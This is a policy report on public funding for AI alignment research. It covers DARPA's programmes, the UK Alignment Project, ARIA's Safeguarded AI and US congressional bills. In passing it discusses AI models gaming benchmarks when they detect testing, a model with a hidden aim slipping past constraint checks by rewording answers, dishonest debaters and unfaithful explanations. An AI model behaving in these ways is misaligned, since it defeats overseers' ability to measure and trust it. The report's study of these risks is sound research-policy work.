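DARPA hires programme managers from universities, companies and the armed forces, usually for three to five years. A manager with an idea has to defend it to the agency's leadership by answering a set of questions named after George Heilmeier, a director in the 1970s. The manager has to explain without jargon what the programme is trying to do, then say how people do it today, what is new about the approach, who would care if it worked, and what it would cost. The manager also has to describe the midterm and final "exams" that would show success, which means thinking about measurement before any researcher gets money.

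DARPA then publishes a call for proposals, briefs possible bidders and typically funds several teams to pursue the same goal by different methods. The work runs in phases that often last a year or two. A separate group, such as a government laboratory or a non-profit contractor, builds the tests and applies them to every team's system. At the end of each phase, the programme manager compares the results with the targets and may drop a team, merge two teams or move money to whichever method is working.

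A programme on sycophancy might aim to reduce by 90% how often a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. Four teams would try different training methods, and an evaluator would test their models on a secret set of questions. The set would also have to include cases where the user is right, because otherwise a team could win by training its model never to change its answer.

### Explainable AI

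DARPA's closest precedent for alignment research is Explainable AI (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021. According to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, it aimed to create AI systems that their users could understand and "appropriately trust". The word "appropriately" matters because a user who trusts a faulty system is worse off than one who ignores it. In a 2017 programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning listed the questions a user should be able to answer, including why the system did one thing rather than another, when it fails and how to correct an error.

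David Gunning, the programme manager, briefed bidders in August 2016 on two test problems. In data analysis, a system might pick out images or events for a human analyst, who had to decide which to accept. In autonomy, a system such as a simulated drone made a series of decisions, and its operator had to judge when to rely on it. Eleven teams built explainable systems, most of them led by universities. Another team, led by the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, reviewed what psychologists know about explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. Oregon State University reported a four-year award of $6.5 million, more than four times the largest grant available under NSF's safety programme. That money paid for user studies as well as new methods.

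The basic experiment compared people who saw only a system's decisions with people who also saw its explanations. The evaluation framework had five measures:

- satisfaction, or how clear and useful people found the explanation;
- mental model, or how well they could predict what the system would do;
- task performance, or whether their own decisions improved;
- trust, or whether they relied on the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong;
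- correctability, or whether they could find and fix its mistakes.

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) looked back on the programme as it ended. Its researchers had run studies with about 12,700 participants, about 1,900 of them supervised and the rest working on their own, for example on an online labour platform. All 11 teams' experiments supported the finding that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for people to need help, and an explanation that took too much effort to absorb could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the system was wrong or the case was unusual, which is when an overseer most needs them.

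Gunning had also expected the most accurate models to be the hardest to explain. But the teams found cases where training a model to produce explanations made it more accurate, probably because the explanations gave it extra information to learn from. This is good for users, but it is also an example of safety-related research that improves capability.

In their retrospective on the programme, Gunning and colleagues concluded that there was no universal solution, because a developer, an analyst and a pilot need different explanations of the same decision. Some measures of an explanation's value changed as people got used to a system, so results from a single session could be misleading. User studies remained the gold standard for evaluating explanations, and the field had no automatic score that could replace them.

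The evaluation also had a weakness in its design. Gunning and Aha describe a framework that the evaluator defined and the developer teams used to test their own systems, so each team had a stake in its own findings. Different teams studied different systems on different tasks, so the results cannot show which method was best. This was much less strict than having an outsider score every team on the same problem.

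A harder problem for alignment is that most of the measures assessed an explanation's effect on the user. An explanation can satisfy people and improve their choices without accurately describing the model's computation. This may be tolerable for an ordinary image classifier, but it is much more dangerous in a model that might have learned to give its overseers reassuring answers. Interpretability researchers now try to check explanations by experimenting on the model's internals, as users of Northeastern's NDIF service do.

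XAI did support some early work of that kind. David Bau and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology acknowledged its funding in papers in which they matched individual units inside image models to recognisable concepts, then switched units off to see what disappeared. Bau now leads NDIF. The programme may therefore have contributed more to alignment through the researchers it supported than through its user studies, although Bau's career alone is weak evidence for judging all 11 teams.

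### Three programmes on robustness and measurement

DARPA's later programmes on trustworthy AI had targets that were easier to score. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which ran in the early 2020s, studied inputs altered to fool a model, such as a road sign with a sticker that makes a vision system misread it. Evaluators measured a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and again under attacks of increasing strength. Many published defences had failed once an attacker knew how they worked, so the evaluators designed attacks against each defence. They released their testing software, Armory, for anyone to use. GARD is probably the clearest case where DARPA's method suits a safety problem, because attacks provide a natural test and a failed defence is easy to recognise.

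DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme, announced in 2024, aims to develop mathematical guarantees about what a model can do. Unlike a benchmark score, such a guarantee would extend to untested questions, for instance by setting a lower limit on how often a model will succeed at a whole class of problems. Some teams develop the theory and others test its predictions against real models. Defining a class is difficult because small changes in wording can make an easy problem hard. Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would not establish how a model will use its abilities.

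Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is closer to military testing than to fundamental research. A red team, which plays the attacker, tries to disrupt autonomous ground and air vehicles under realistic conditions. This tests whether attacks that work in a laboratory also work in the field, and how much they damage the mission. SABER's results could help commanders decide what to deploy, but they will provide little evidence about whether a general-purpose model pursues its users' intentions.

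### The Action Plan's instruction

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, called for a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, led by DARPA in collaboration with the NSF and the Department of Commerce's CAISI. It made separate recommendations on evaluation. Breaking Defense reported the plan's rationale for the programme, which was that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan provided no money, so DARPA and its partners had to fund the programme from their budgets.

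Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, called the instruction "great to see". He wanted the programme to take on more problems that industry neglects, such as interactions between AI agents.

DARPA launched the programme as AI Forge, but the public call came more than ten months after the plan. In January 2026 the agency held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. On 1 June it published a research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), and a request for information from universities. The agenda has 15 challenges, five in each of the plan's three areas. One is the security of groups of agents, as O'Brien had hoped.

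Much of the agenda is alignment research under other names. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", and it lists training objectives that fail to capture what people want among the causes of failure. In interpretability, it wants methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress. It also wants to automate explanation, but warns that this risks producing "fluent but unfaithful narratives", the same gap as in XAI's user studies. Another challenge is how people can evaluate scientific work by AI systems that know more than they do, which is a concrete application of scalable oversight.

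DARPA justifies the work with the public-good argument in military terms. It says companies underfund these problems because they lack an immediate commercial payoff, and it hopes to reduce the risk enough for companies to invest later. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the programme as a way for alignment research to reach government and military use.

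### Money, terms and progress

DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes university-led projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year, with "several" awards annually. But the first competition capped projects at $1.5 million including overheads, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the contractor that operates the programme's website. Computing was provided separately, as cloud services rather than cash. Riverside Research, a non-profit, handles submissions and signs the subcontracts.

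By late August 2026 the first competition had closed and 129 institutions had joined, but the site listed no active projects. As of 4 December 2026 DARPA did not appear to have named any winning teams or published a total budget. If "several" means five to ten awards at the first competition's cap, the programme would spend $7.5 million to $15 million a year on projects, about the scale of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. This is a guess based on the published limits and excludes computing and administration.

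GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle and a new fourth area, AI assurance, which covers verifying difficult results and justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. In late November the page still gave 23 October as the date for publishing the next schedule, so either the programme was running late or nobody had updated the page.

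AI Forge differs from a classic DARPA programme in several ways:

| | Classic DARPA programme | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the teams | A programme manager, with expert advice | A governing council, after a pitch day |
| What teams work on | Usually one shared goal | One challenge per proposal, from a published list |
| Duration | Several years, in phases | 12 months |
| How results are judged | Tests by a separate evaluator | A demonstration to the council |

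Because awards are short and DARPA revises the agenda every six months, the work should stay closer to current models than it did at NSF, where some grants began 19 months after the call. But a year is very little time for fundamental research. A team has to hire people, learn an unfamiliar model and produce something to demonstrate, while its lead investigator may spend only a fifth of their working time on the project. Projects with predictable results will look safer to applicants, much as they do in peer review. Without rival teams and a common test, the council may also find it hard to tell whether a method that demonstrates well is useful.

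DARPA promises universities access to frontier-scale models and computing, which would be worth more than the cash if it included the internals of closed models. The first competition's rules mention model credits and cloud access but do not promise access to internals. One interpretability challenge is explicitly about explaining failures without seeing inside the model, which suggests that the agency expects this lack of access to continue.

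### Which problems suit the DARPA model

In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney identified the main features of the DARPA model as administrative flexibility and programme directors' authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. They argued that the model suits research with a practical mission, on a technology at an early stage of improvement, in a field where existing institutions connect ideas, money and users badly.

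Alignment meets most of these conditions. It has a practical goal, its methods are immature, and the field is poorly connected, since companies hold the strongest models while many of the people who would publish their findings work elsewhere. It is doubtful whether alignment meets the condition on the state of the technology. The economists had in mind a technology whose performance starts low and then climbs steeply, as that of early solar cells did. Defences against attacks can plausibly improve in this way, but researchers do not yet agree on how to measure progress in determining what a model's goals are.

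Some evidence suggests that this discretion is useful. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that programme directors at ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's version of DARPA, favoured proposals on which outside reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. Such proposals tend to lose in ordinary peer review. The study shows that directors chose riskier ideas, but not that those ideas worked. Its findings also may not carry over to alignment, because engineers in energy can usually agree on what makes a battery better.

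*Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), by Sabrina Howell and co-authors, gives a reason for caution about goals that officials specify in detail. It studied an Air Force programme of small research awards to companies. Some competitions specified the technology the Air Force wanted, while others, running at the same time, let firms propose whatever they thought it could use. The economists compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, which should differ in little except the award. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to attract venture capital and to sell its technology to the military. Winning a competition that specified the technology had neither effect, though it did help firms win more awards of the same kind.

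These companies had products to sell, so the outcomes do not apply directly to university research on alignment. A DARPA programme also differs from a conventional Air Force topic because it usually fixes the goal and leaves the method to the teams. Still, the study is evidence against designing an alignment programme around one official's favourite technique. AI Forge's challenges are broad enough to avoid that mistake, but their results will be hard to compare.

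### The missing metric

If nobody agrees on how to measure alignment, a programme manager cannot set a target for the "exams" to test. A poor target could be worse than none, since several well-funded teams would compete to meet it. Given the correlations that Ren and colleagues found, a team told to raise its TruthfulQA score could have done so just by using a bigger model.

DARPA's agenda describes today's static benchmarks as poor predictors of real performance and notes that capable agents can game them if they learn that they are being tested. It therefore treats better measurement as a research problem in both control and robustness. It seems right to work on measurement before setting performance targets. A manager can fund one group to build tests and another to break them, then set targets only for the tests that survive.

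XAI is a partial precedent for alignment research, because it began without an accepted measure of a good explanation and ended with a usable set of measures. Developing them took four years and thousands of participants, and they still didn't test whether an explanation was true. Parts of alignment are easier to measure. A researcher can measure sycophancy, or plant a hidden behaviour in a model and score teams on whether they find it. Both tasks have a known correct answer, although a method that finds a planted flaw may not find one that arose by accident. For questions with no foreseeable test, longer and more flexible awards like those HHMI gave its biologists seem more suitable.

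### A defence department as paymaster

A defence agency will prefer problems that matter to defence. None of AI Forge's 15 original challenges is about sycophancy or harm to people who confide in a chatbot. The agenda also assumes answers to some questions that safety researchers might want to examine. For example, in the challenge on systems that keep learning after deployment, DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to secure the process.

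Military and civilian needs for alignment research still overlap considerably. Soldiers and hospital administrators both need to know when a task is beyond a model's abilities, and a method for tracing the cause of a model's decision is useful to both. The narrower focus of defence funding would be a serious problem if defence became the only federal source of alignment money, which is a real possibility if NSF's budget falls by half.

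Companies may shape the agenda as much as the military does. On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA offers frontier companies a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Their engineers know the models best, and the programme needs their cooperation. But a company benefits from tests that its own products can pass, so CAISI or another body that sells no products would need a strong voice in the verification work.

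AI Forge's published terms require every project to be fundamental research and call for permissive open-source licences, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone reuse the code. On paper, these terms are more open than those of many university grants, so there is less reason here to fear that military funding means secret results. But DARPA also asked universities whether they could handle classified work, so later stages might be different.

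The rules on who may take part are tighter. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and the principal investigators must be citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can join a team, but they need approval before the pitch phase. This is a real drawback because American laboratories in the field depend heavily on students from abroad. The independent non-profits that do much of today's alignment research cannot apply on their own, though a university may bring one in as a partner if Riverside Research approves.

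Besides AI Forge, researchers can submit proposals to DARPA through the *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), a general call, open until August 2027, for ideas outside the office's existing programmes. An alignment researcher could use it to propose a problem that officials had not listed, but would still have to show how the work would help national security.

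## The United Kingdom's Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI programme

The British government runs two programmes that the United States could copy. The Alignment Project has divided £27 million among 60 projects in fields from mathematics to economics. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also tests frontier models, manages it. The second programme, Safeguarded AI, committed £59 million to one technical idea, then abandoned a large part of the plan little more than a year after work began. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund high-risk research. ARIA's programme directors have much the same power as DARPA's programme managers.

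### The Alignment Project's agenda

UK AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. Its research agenda, *Our priority research areas*, starts from two problems: how to prevent an AI system from taking dangerous actions even if it tries to, and how to design systems that do not try to take them. The agenda turns these into questions for separate disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so a psychologist or an economist can find a suitable problem without first learning the whole field.

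UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* shows how specific the questions are. Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires, which matters for scalable oversight because the supervisor's time is limited. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. This works only if lies are easier to expose than to defend. However, UK AISI notes in its call for more trials with human participants that dishonest debaters in earlier experiments with people could win by using ambiguous language.

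In a newer version, called prover-estimator debate, one model (the prover) breaks a hard claim into smaller ones, and another (the estimator) judges how likely each is to be true. Theorists have shown that, under certain assumptions, the prover's claims are correct most of the time once neither side can gain by changing its strategy. But their proof that a good enough estimator exists depends on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. UK AISI suspects that exponential running time is unavoidable, and asked applicants to prove this or find a counterexample. It also asked them to look for natural assumptions under which a faster algorithm would work.

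Another problem arises in tasks with many acceptable answers, such as giving research advice. A model with a hidden aim could always choose the acceptable answer that serves that aim, and no single answer would look wrong. One could limit its freedom by accepting only answers whose text produces a certain code when run through a fixed formula. But UK AISI points out that the model could keep rewording its preferred answer until it produced the right code.

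These problems fit the public-good argument well, since a company can't easily sell a theorem about debate. But theorems about idealised provers may not apply to real language models. The forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". UK AISI also included experimental topics, such as interpretability and benchmark design. It concedes that some areas have more detail only because its staff and collaborators have worked on them.

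### Selection and support

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a process that asks for little at first and gives promising applicants a good deal of help:

1. Applicants submit an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget.
2. UK AISI scores it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver.
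3. Each shortlisted applicant works for four weeks with a "research sponsor" to improve the plan.
4. A panel that is independent of the sponsors assesses the full application. Each outside funder may also score it by its own criteria.
5. Successful teams normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so fewer than one in 13 applicants succeeded, but more than half of those shortlisted did. NSF, by contrast, required a full proposal before any review. The British method wastes less of unsuccessful applicants' time and probably suits newcomers to the subject.

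The Alignment Project was also fairly quick to make awards. UK AISI planned to decide by 19 November 2025, ten weeks after the September deadline, but did not announce the awards until 20 February 2026, a little over five months after the deadline. NSF's known second-round projects took considerably longer than that to start.

Most awards range from £50,000 to £1 million. The average is about £450,000 (£27 million divided by 60), well below the average in NSF's first round of safety projects. But British grantees can also get computing resources. CIFAR, the research organisation that handles Canada's contribution, put the cloud credits from Amazon Web Services at up to £5 million on top of the cash. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* also lists credits for querying commercial models, possible venture capital investment, and an alignment researcher at the institute with whom grantees can discuss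 their work.

Universities, non-profits and companies can all apply, and so can foreigners. This is much more open than AI Forge.

### Three projects

The winning projects are spread across eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). UK AISI illustrated their range with three examples, from computer science, economics and physics-inspired work on training.

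LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system it calls Scientist AI, which records where web data came from and how reliable it is so that the model can tell fact from opinion. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, which should give it less incentive to deceive. A readable exchange may still omit what drove the answer, a problem that DARPA's Explainable AI programme also did not solve.

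Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the economics of writing rules that give self-interested participants good incentives, to AI alignment. They will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They will also study "memory design", in which a developer decides what a system remembers. This has no real equivalent among people. An inspector could, for instance, ask a system a question, erase its memory of the exchange, then ask again and check whether the answers agree. The project depends more on theory than on computing power, so a modest grant may fund much of the work.

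At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Developers can't predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and the team wants to find out whether developers can use it to steer training towards aligned solutions. The team will also test whether a change to the model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance. If only the architecture change works, the fund will have paid for a capability improvement.

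### The missing second round

When it announced the awards, UK AISI said the next round would open in the summer of 2026. By 13 August it had dropped this plan, writing on its website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason, but said it expected to offer other academic grants.

Staffing may have been a factor. Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist at the launch and one of the researchers who proposed debate, now heads Resolution, the new research organisation that Coefficient Giving funds. This is only a guess, as the institute's notice does not link the two events.

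The website listed no results from the funded projects in August either, but that was less than six months after the announcement, too early to hold it against them. Every grantee must eventually submit a report on findings and impact. If UK AISI publishes those reports, outsiders will be able to judge the fund much better.

### Safeguarded AI's technical bet

In *Safeguarded AI*, the original thesis for ARIA's programme, Dalrymple (2024) argued that an evaluation can reveal a problem but provides little assurance when it finds none. If a model answers 10,000 test questions safely, a statistician can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only on questions drawn in the same way. That estimate doesn't cover users who write different kinds of prompts or connect the model to other software.

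David Dalrymple, then the programme director, wanted a guarantee covering every situation within a defined range. He proposed to get it from a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools that would establish what another AI system could do in a particular job before letting it act. For an AI controller on an electricity grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants build a world model, a mathematical description of the grid, its demand, its weather and its possible faults. It also has to represent uncertainties to which nobody can honestly assign a probability.
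2. People write a formal specification of what must not happen. It might limit the chance that the controller causes a blackout that would not have occurred if the controller had done nothing.
3. Developers train the controller to perform well and to be easy to verify.
4. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model. It writes the proof down as a certificate.
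5. A small program checks the certificate. Engineers can understand and verify this checker, so they need not trust the AI that found the proof.
6. While the controller runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model. If verification fails, a simpler backup controller with stronger guarantees takes over.

The claim in the certificate has a simple form. If *A* describes the permitted starting conditions and *p* is the highest acceptable risk, then for every start within *A*,

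Pr(harm before time *t*) ≤ *p*.

The plan is appealing because finding a proof (step 4) can take an enormous search, but checking one (step 5) is mechanical. A powerful AI can therefore do the search even if it is untrustworthy.

The weak points are the world model and the specification, because a proof based on a faulty description of the grid guarantees nothing about the real grid. Dalrymple wanted human teams to audit both, and he looked for applications where the science was already well understood, such as power dispatch and supply chains. That choice of applications was sensible, but it left out the harder part of alignment, where nobody knows how to write the specification.

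Dalrymple also had a political aim. In his model of international competition, governments and companies would find it rational to cooperate if safe AI needed less than 15 years of research and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. He wanted a successful demonstration to persuade them that both conditions held.

### Why ARIA changed the plan

The programme began in mid-2024 with three parts, and ARIA has since changed all of them:

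| Part | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Continues, with a wider scope and another £18 million |
| Machine learning | One £18 million grant to a non-profit to build the AI components | Cancelled |
| Applications | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and similar systems | Early projects run to completion; new money goes to cybersecurity |

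The machine-learning grant was the largest single commitment. ARIA first funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It then opened the main competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October 2025, but stopped it around that date without choosing a winner.

Dalrymple explained the decision that November in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the skills the £18 million was meant to develop, and he told colleagues he would probably not pick a winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed during a call.

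The applications part changed a few months later. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. This undermined the case for the gatekeeper as a global safety measure. A gatekeeper protects a grid operator who chooses to use one, but it can't stop an attacker from using a capable model without one. ARIA therefore cancelled the next round of grid and supply-chain projects and turned to defence against cyberattacks. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and his deputy Nora Ammann took over.

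Ammann's revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) gives the same account of AI progress and adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to help "fleets" of AI agents write software with mathematical proofs that it is correct.

Proofs of this kind used to take a huge amount of work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took about 27 person-years. It also cites a benchmark on which off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language but only 27% in another. ARIA set aside £20 million for three to six teams and one independent attacker. In each eight-week cycle, the teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the attacker spends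 one week trying to break it, and they spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target.

The call's planned start date was 1 September. On 3 December 2026, ARIA still said on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it would name the winners "in the coming months", and a smaller call was open on a rolling basis.

Cancelling the £18 million grant looks like a good decision on the evidence ARIA had. But the cancelled team was also supposed to train provably safe controllers, and better proof-writing models don't automatically provide those. ARIA also hopes AI companies will use its open-source tools to train models in formal reasoning, so it now counts improved capability as a benefit.

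The remaining work is only partly alignment research. Checking AI-written code against a specification is a useful form of oversight that works even if the model is untrustworthy, but it doesn't show what the model was trying to do or whether the specification matched what its users wanted.

### The portfolio and the single bet

The cancelled ARIA grant would have been worth about 40 average Alignment Project awards. Whether one large grant is better than many small ones depends largely on whether the parts of the research have to work together. A gatekeeper needs a modelling language, a checker, trained models and a user who will try the result, and a funder can't expect 60 independent teams to produce compatible parts. Debate theory, memory design and optimiser research can proceed separately, so a portfolio of smaller grants suits them.

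Funding a variety of projects raises the chance that at least one produces something important. If each of 60 independent projects has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The chance is lower if the projects share an assumption, for example that methods developed on small models will work on frontier ones, because they could then all fail together. Small awards may also lower each project's chance of success, especially in experiments that need large models.

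Safeguarded AI's original plan failed because ARIA misjudged how fast commercial models would improve, how openly companies would release them, and how ready governments would be to cooperate, not because of the mathematics. The whole programme depended on those judgements. A portfolio of projects would have suffered less from the same surprises.

ARIA divided its funding into phases, so it could stop before spending the largest sum. The Alignment Project can stop paying a team that misses its milestones, but UK AISI has not described a similar way to move money from weak lines of research to strong ones during the round. A funder that never does this gets the benefits of a varied portfolio but learns little from it. The United States could begin with many small awards and later concentrate money on the few that worked. That would require a second round, which the Alignment Project does not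 yet have.

### Laboratory money in a public fund

The Alignment Project is only partly a government programme. Its backers include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropies and venture funds, and four technology companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. UK AISI's announcement of the awards gives a figure only for OpenAI's contribution. That £5.6 million is about 21% of the fund and nearly half of the £12 million added in February 2026.

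The companies' money let the fund support more projects, and their credits let academics run experiments that most universities can't afford. At the launch, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year, so even the original £15 million was substantial by that narrow count.

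The risk to independence lies mainly in the choice of projects. A company can favour methods its engineers would like to have over studies that might embarrass it, because each funder may score applications by its own criteria. The final panel's independence doesn't prevent this, because the panel is separated from the staff who coached the applicants but not from the funders. UK AISI also relies on the companies for early access to their models, which gives it another reason to keep them content.

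There is no public evidence that a company blocked or promoted a project. Anthropic and Amazon had been partners from the start, but OpenAI's backing became public on the same day as the awards, so OpenAI may have had little part in choosing them. The fund also supports LawZero, whose approach is a deliberate alternative to the agents that the laboratories sell. Company money therefore hasn't confined the fund to the companies' own methods, although one example is weak evidence about how it treated the proposals that failed.

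NSF handled the same problem more strictly by keeping Open Philanthropy out of decisions on its safety programme. An American fund that takes money from AI companies should be at least as strict, because those companies, unlike a charity, have a commercial interest in the results. It could also publish each company's contribution, guarantee grantees the right to publish, and use only public money to test a donor's model. Companies might give less on those terms, but the fund would keep the independence that justifies a public programme.

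### What would be hard to copy in the United States

Both programmes are small compared with the budgets of US research agencies. GovConExec converts the Alignment Project's £27 million to about $36 million, or 0.4% of NSF's 2026 budget. At the same exchange rate, Safeguarded AI costs about $79 million over three and a half years, and its annual cost is less than 0.5% of the president's 2027 budget request for DARPA.

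Hiring is a bigger obstacle. UK AISI says that it built a "unique structure" inside government to operate like a start-up, and that it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The sponsor system depends on these staff. An American fund ten times as large, with the same process, would need enough experts to coach about a thousand shortlisted applicants for four weeks each. Most federal agencies can't match the laboratories' salaries or hire as quickly, and private funders already struggle to find qualified grantmakers. DARPA has more freedom to recruit from outside on short terms, so it could copy ARIA more easily than NSF could copy UK AISI. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, led the DARPA programme on verified software that ARIA now takes as its model.

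The budget process would cause trouble too. ARIA could plan its spending through 2027 and move £18 million between parts of the programme on its leaders' authority. An American agency can make multiyear awards, but it often pays them in annual instalments that depend on later appropriations. It may also need approval from congressional committees to move a large sum between budget lines. Researchers waiting for the second round found that the British system doesn't guarantee continuity either.

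The host agency would also need legal authority to accept company contributions, because federal agencies generally can't add private money to their budgets unless Congress allows it. NSF has that permission, which let it accept Open Philanthropy's grant, but Congress would have to check that any other host agency had it too.

If the United States copied the Alignment Project, openness to foreign applicants would be the hardest feature to defend politically, but dropping it would perhaps do the least harm. Britain had to look abroad for much of its talent, and two of the three projects that UK AISI chose as illustrations are at American universities. An American fund restricted to domestic institutions would still reach many of the same people.

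## Prizes, grants and a national programme: proposals from Congress and think tanks

Agencies can fund alignment research under existing law, and NSF and DARPA have done so. Several members of Congress want to require or encourage more of it, mostly through prizes. None of their proposals had become law by early December 2026. Think tanks have suggested larger programmes, including one that would cost several billion dollars.

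### What Congress has proposed

Only one of the five proposals compared here gives a total budget for the research. The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (S. 3336), which Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, would authorize $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, an average of $2 million a year. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to start at least one prize competition for interpretability and one for robustness against attacks within 270 days of enactment.

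The bill defines interpretability partly by how accurately people can understand a model's decisions, which should rule out plausible but false explanations. For robustness, it calls for "capable" models that resist attacks in at least one high-risk use, so a model that refused every request shouldn't win. It also allows the contest to include an attack stage.

The criteria for judging interpretability are much vaguer. The Secretary must consider how broadly a result applies, how useful it is in practice and how likely it is to create a standard. Expert judges could easily disagree about all three. Homeland Security would have to consult NIST and NSF, and could pay another organisation to run the contests. Outside help would probably be wise, because the department isn't a major funder of machine-learning research.

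Representative Kevin Kiley introduced *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (H.R. 6402) on the same day. His bill would have the National Academy of Sciences give grants for safe AI models and research. The academy is a private non-profit that mainly advises the government, so it would probably need many more staff to run a large grant programme.

Kiley's bill doesn't specify an amount of funding. The academy would have a year to send Congress a detailed plan, a timetable and a proposed funding request. It would also have to write guiding principles after taking public comments. Congress would then have to appropriate the funds, so the first grants could easily be two years away. Kiley introduced a bill with the same stated purpose in October 2023, and it lapsed.

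Under the *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, NSF would award prizes of at least $1 million to each winner, and could offer more than $50 million. Safety, robustness and interpretability share one of the act's 16 categories with privacy, bias and other topics. NSF would have to hold a cancer competition worth at least $10 million to each winner, but would not have to hold one on safety.

The prize money would come from other agencies, state and local governments, companies and non-profits, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes*. The bill would bar NSF from considering a donor's support when choosing winners, but it has no similar rule for choosing the challenges. A company could therefore offer money for a topic that suits it, a risk much like the one in Britain's Alignment Project.

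The two broadest proposals provide for prizes run by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), from two Republican and two Democratic senators, would permit OSTP to run them. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require it to.

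Both programmes have nearly the same list of 14 possible priorities. It includes interpretability, control and "steerability" (the ability to direct a model's behaviour, a large part of alignment), but also border security, ship design and wireless communications. The first stated purpose of both programmes is to speed up the development of AI systems in the United States, so officials could follow the text and spend nothing on alignment.

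| Proposal | Agency and instrument | Sum | Who could win | Closest wording to alignment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3336 | Homeland Security prizes | $10 million over five years | US-based entities, citizens and permanent residents | Interpretability and adversarial robustness | In committee on 1 September 2026 |
| H.R. 6402 | National Academy of Sciences grants | None set | Not specified | "consonance with human values" | In committee on 1 September 2026 |
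| AI Grand Challenges Act | NSF prizes | At least $1 million per winner, with no appropriation | US-based entities, citizens and permanent residents | Safety, within one of 16 categories | No action between February and June 2026 |
| S. 3952 | Optional OSTP prizes | None in the prize provisions | US-based entities, citizens and permanent residents | Control and steerability | Sent to committee in February 2026 |
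| Great American AI Act draft | Required OSTP prizes | None in the prize provisions | US-based entities, citizens and permanent residents | Control and steerability | Split into separate bills |

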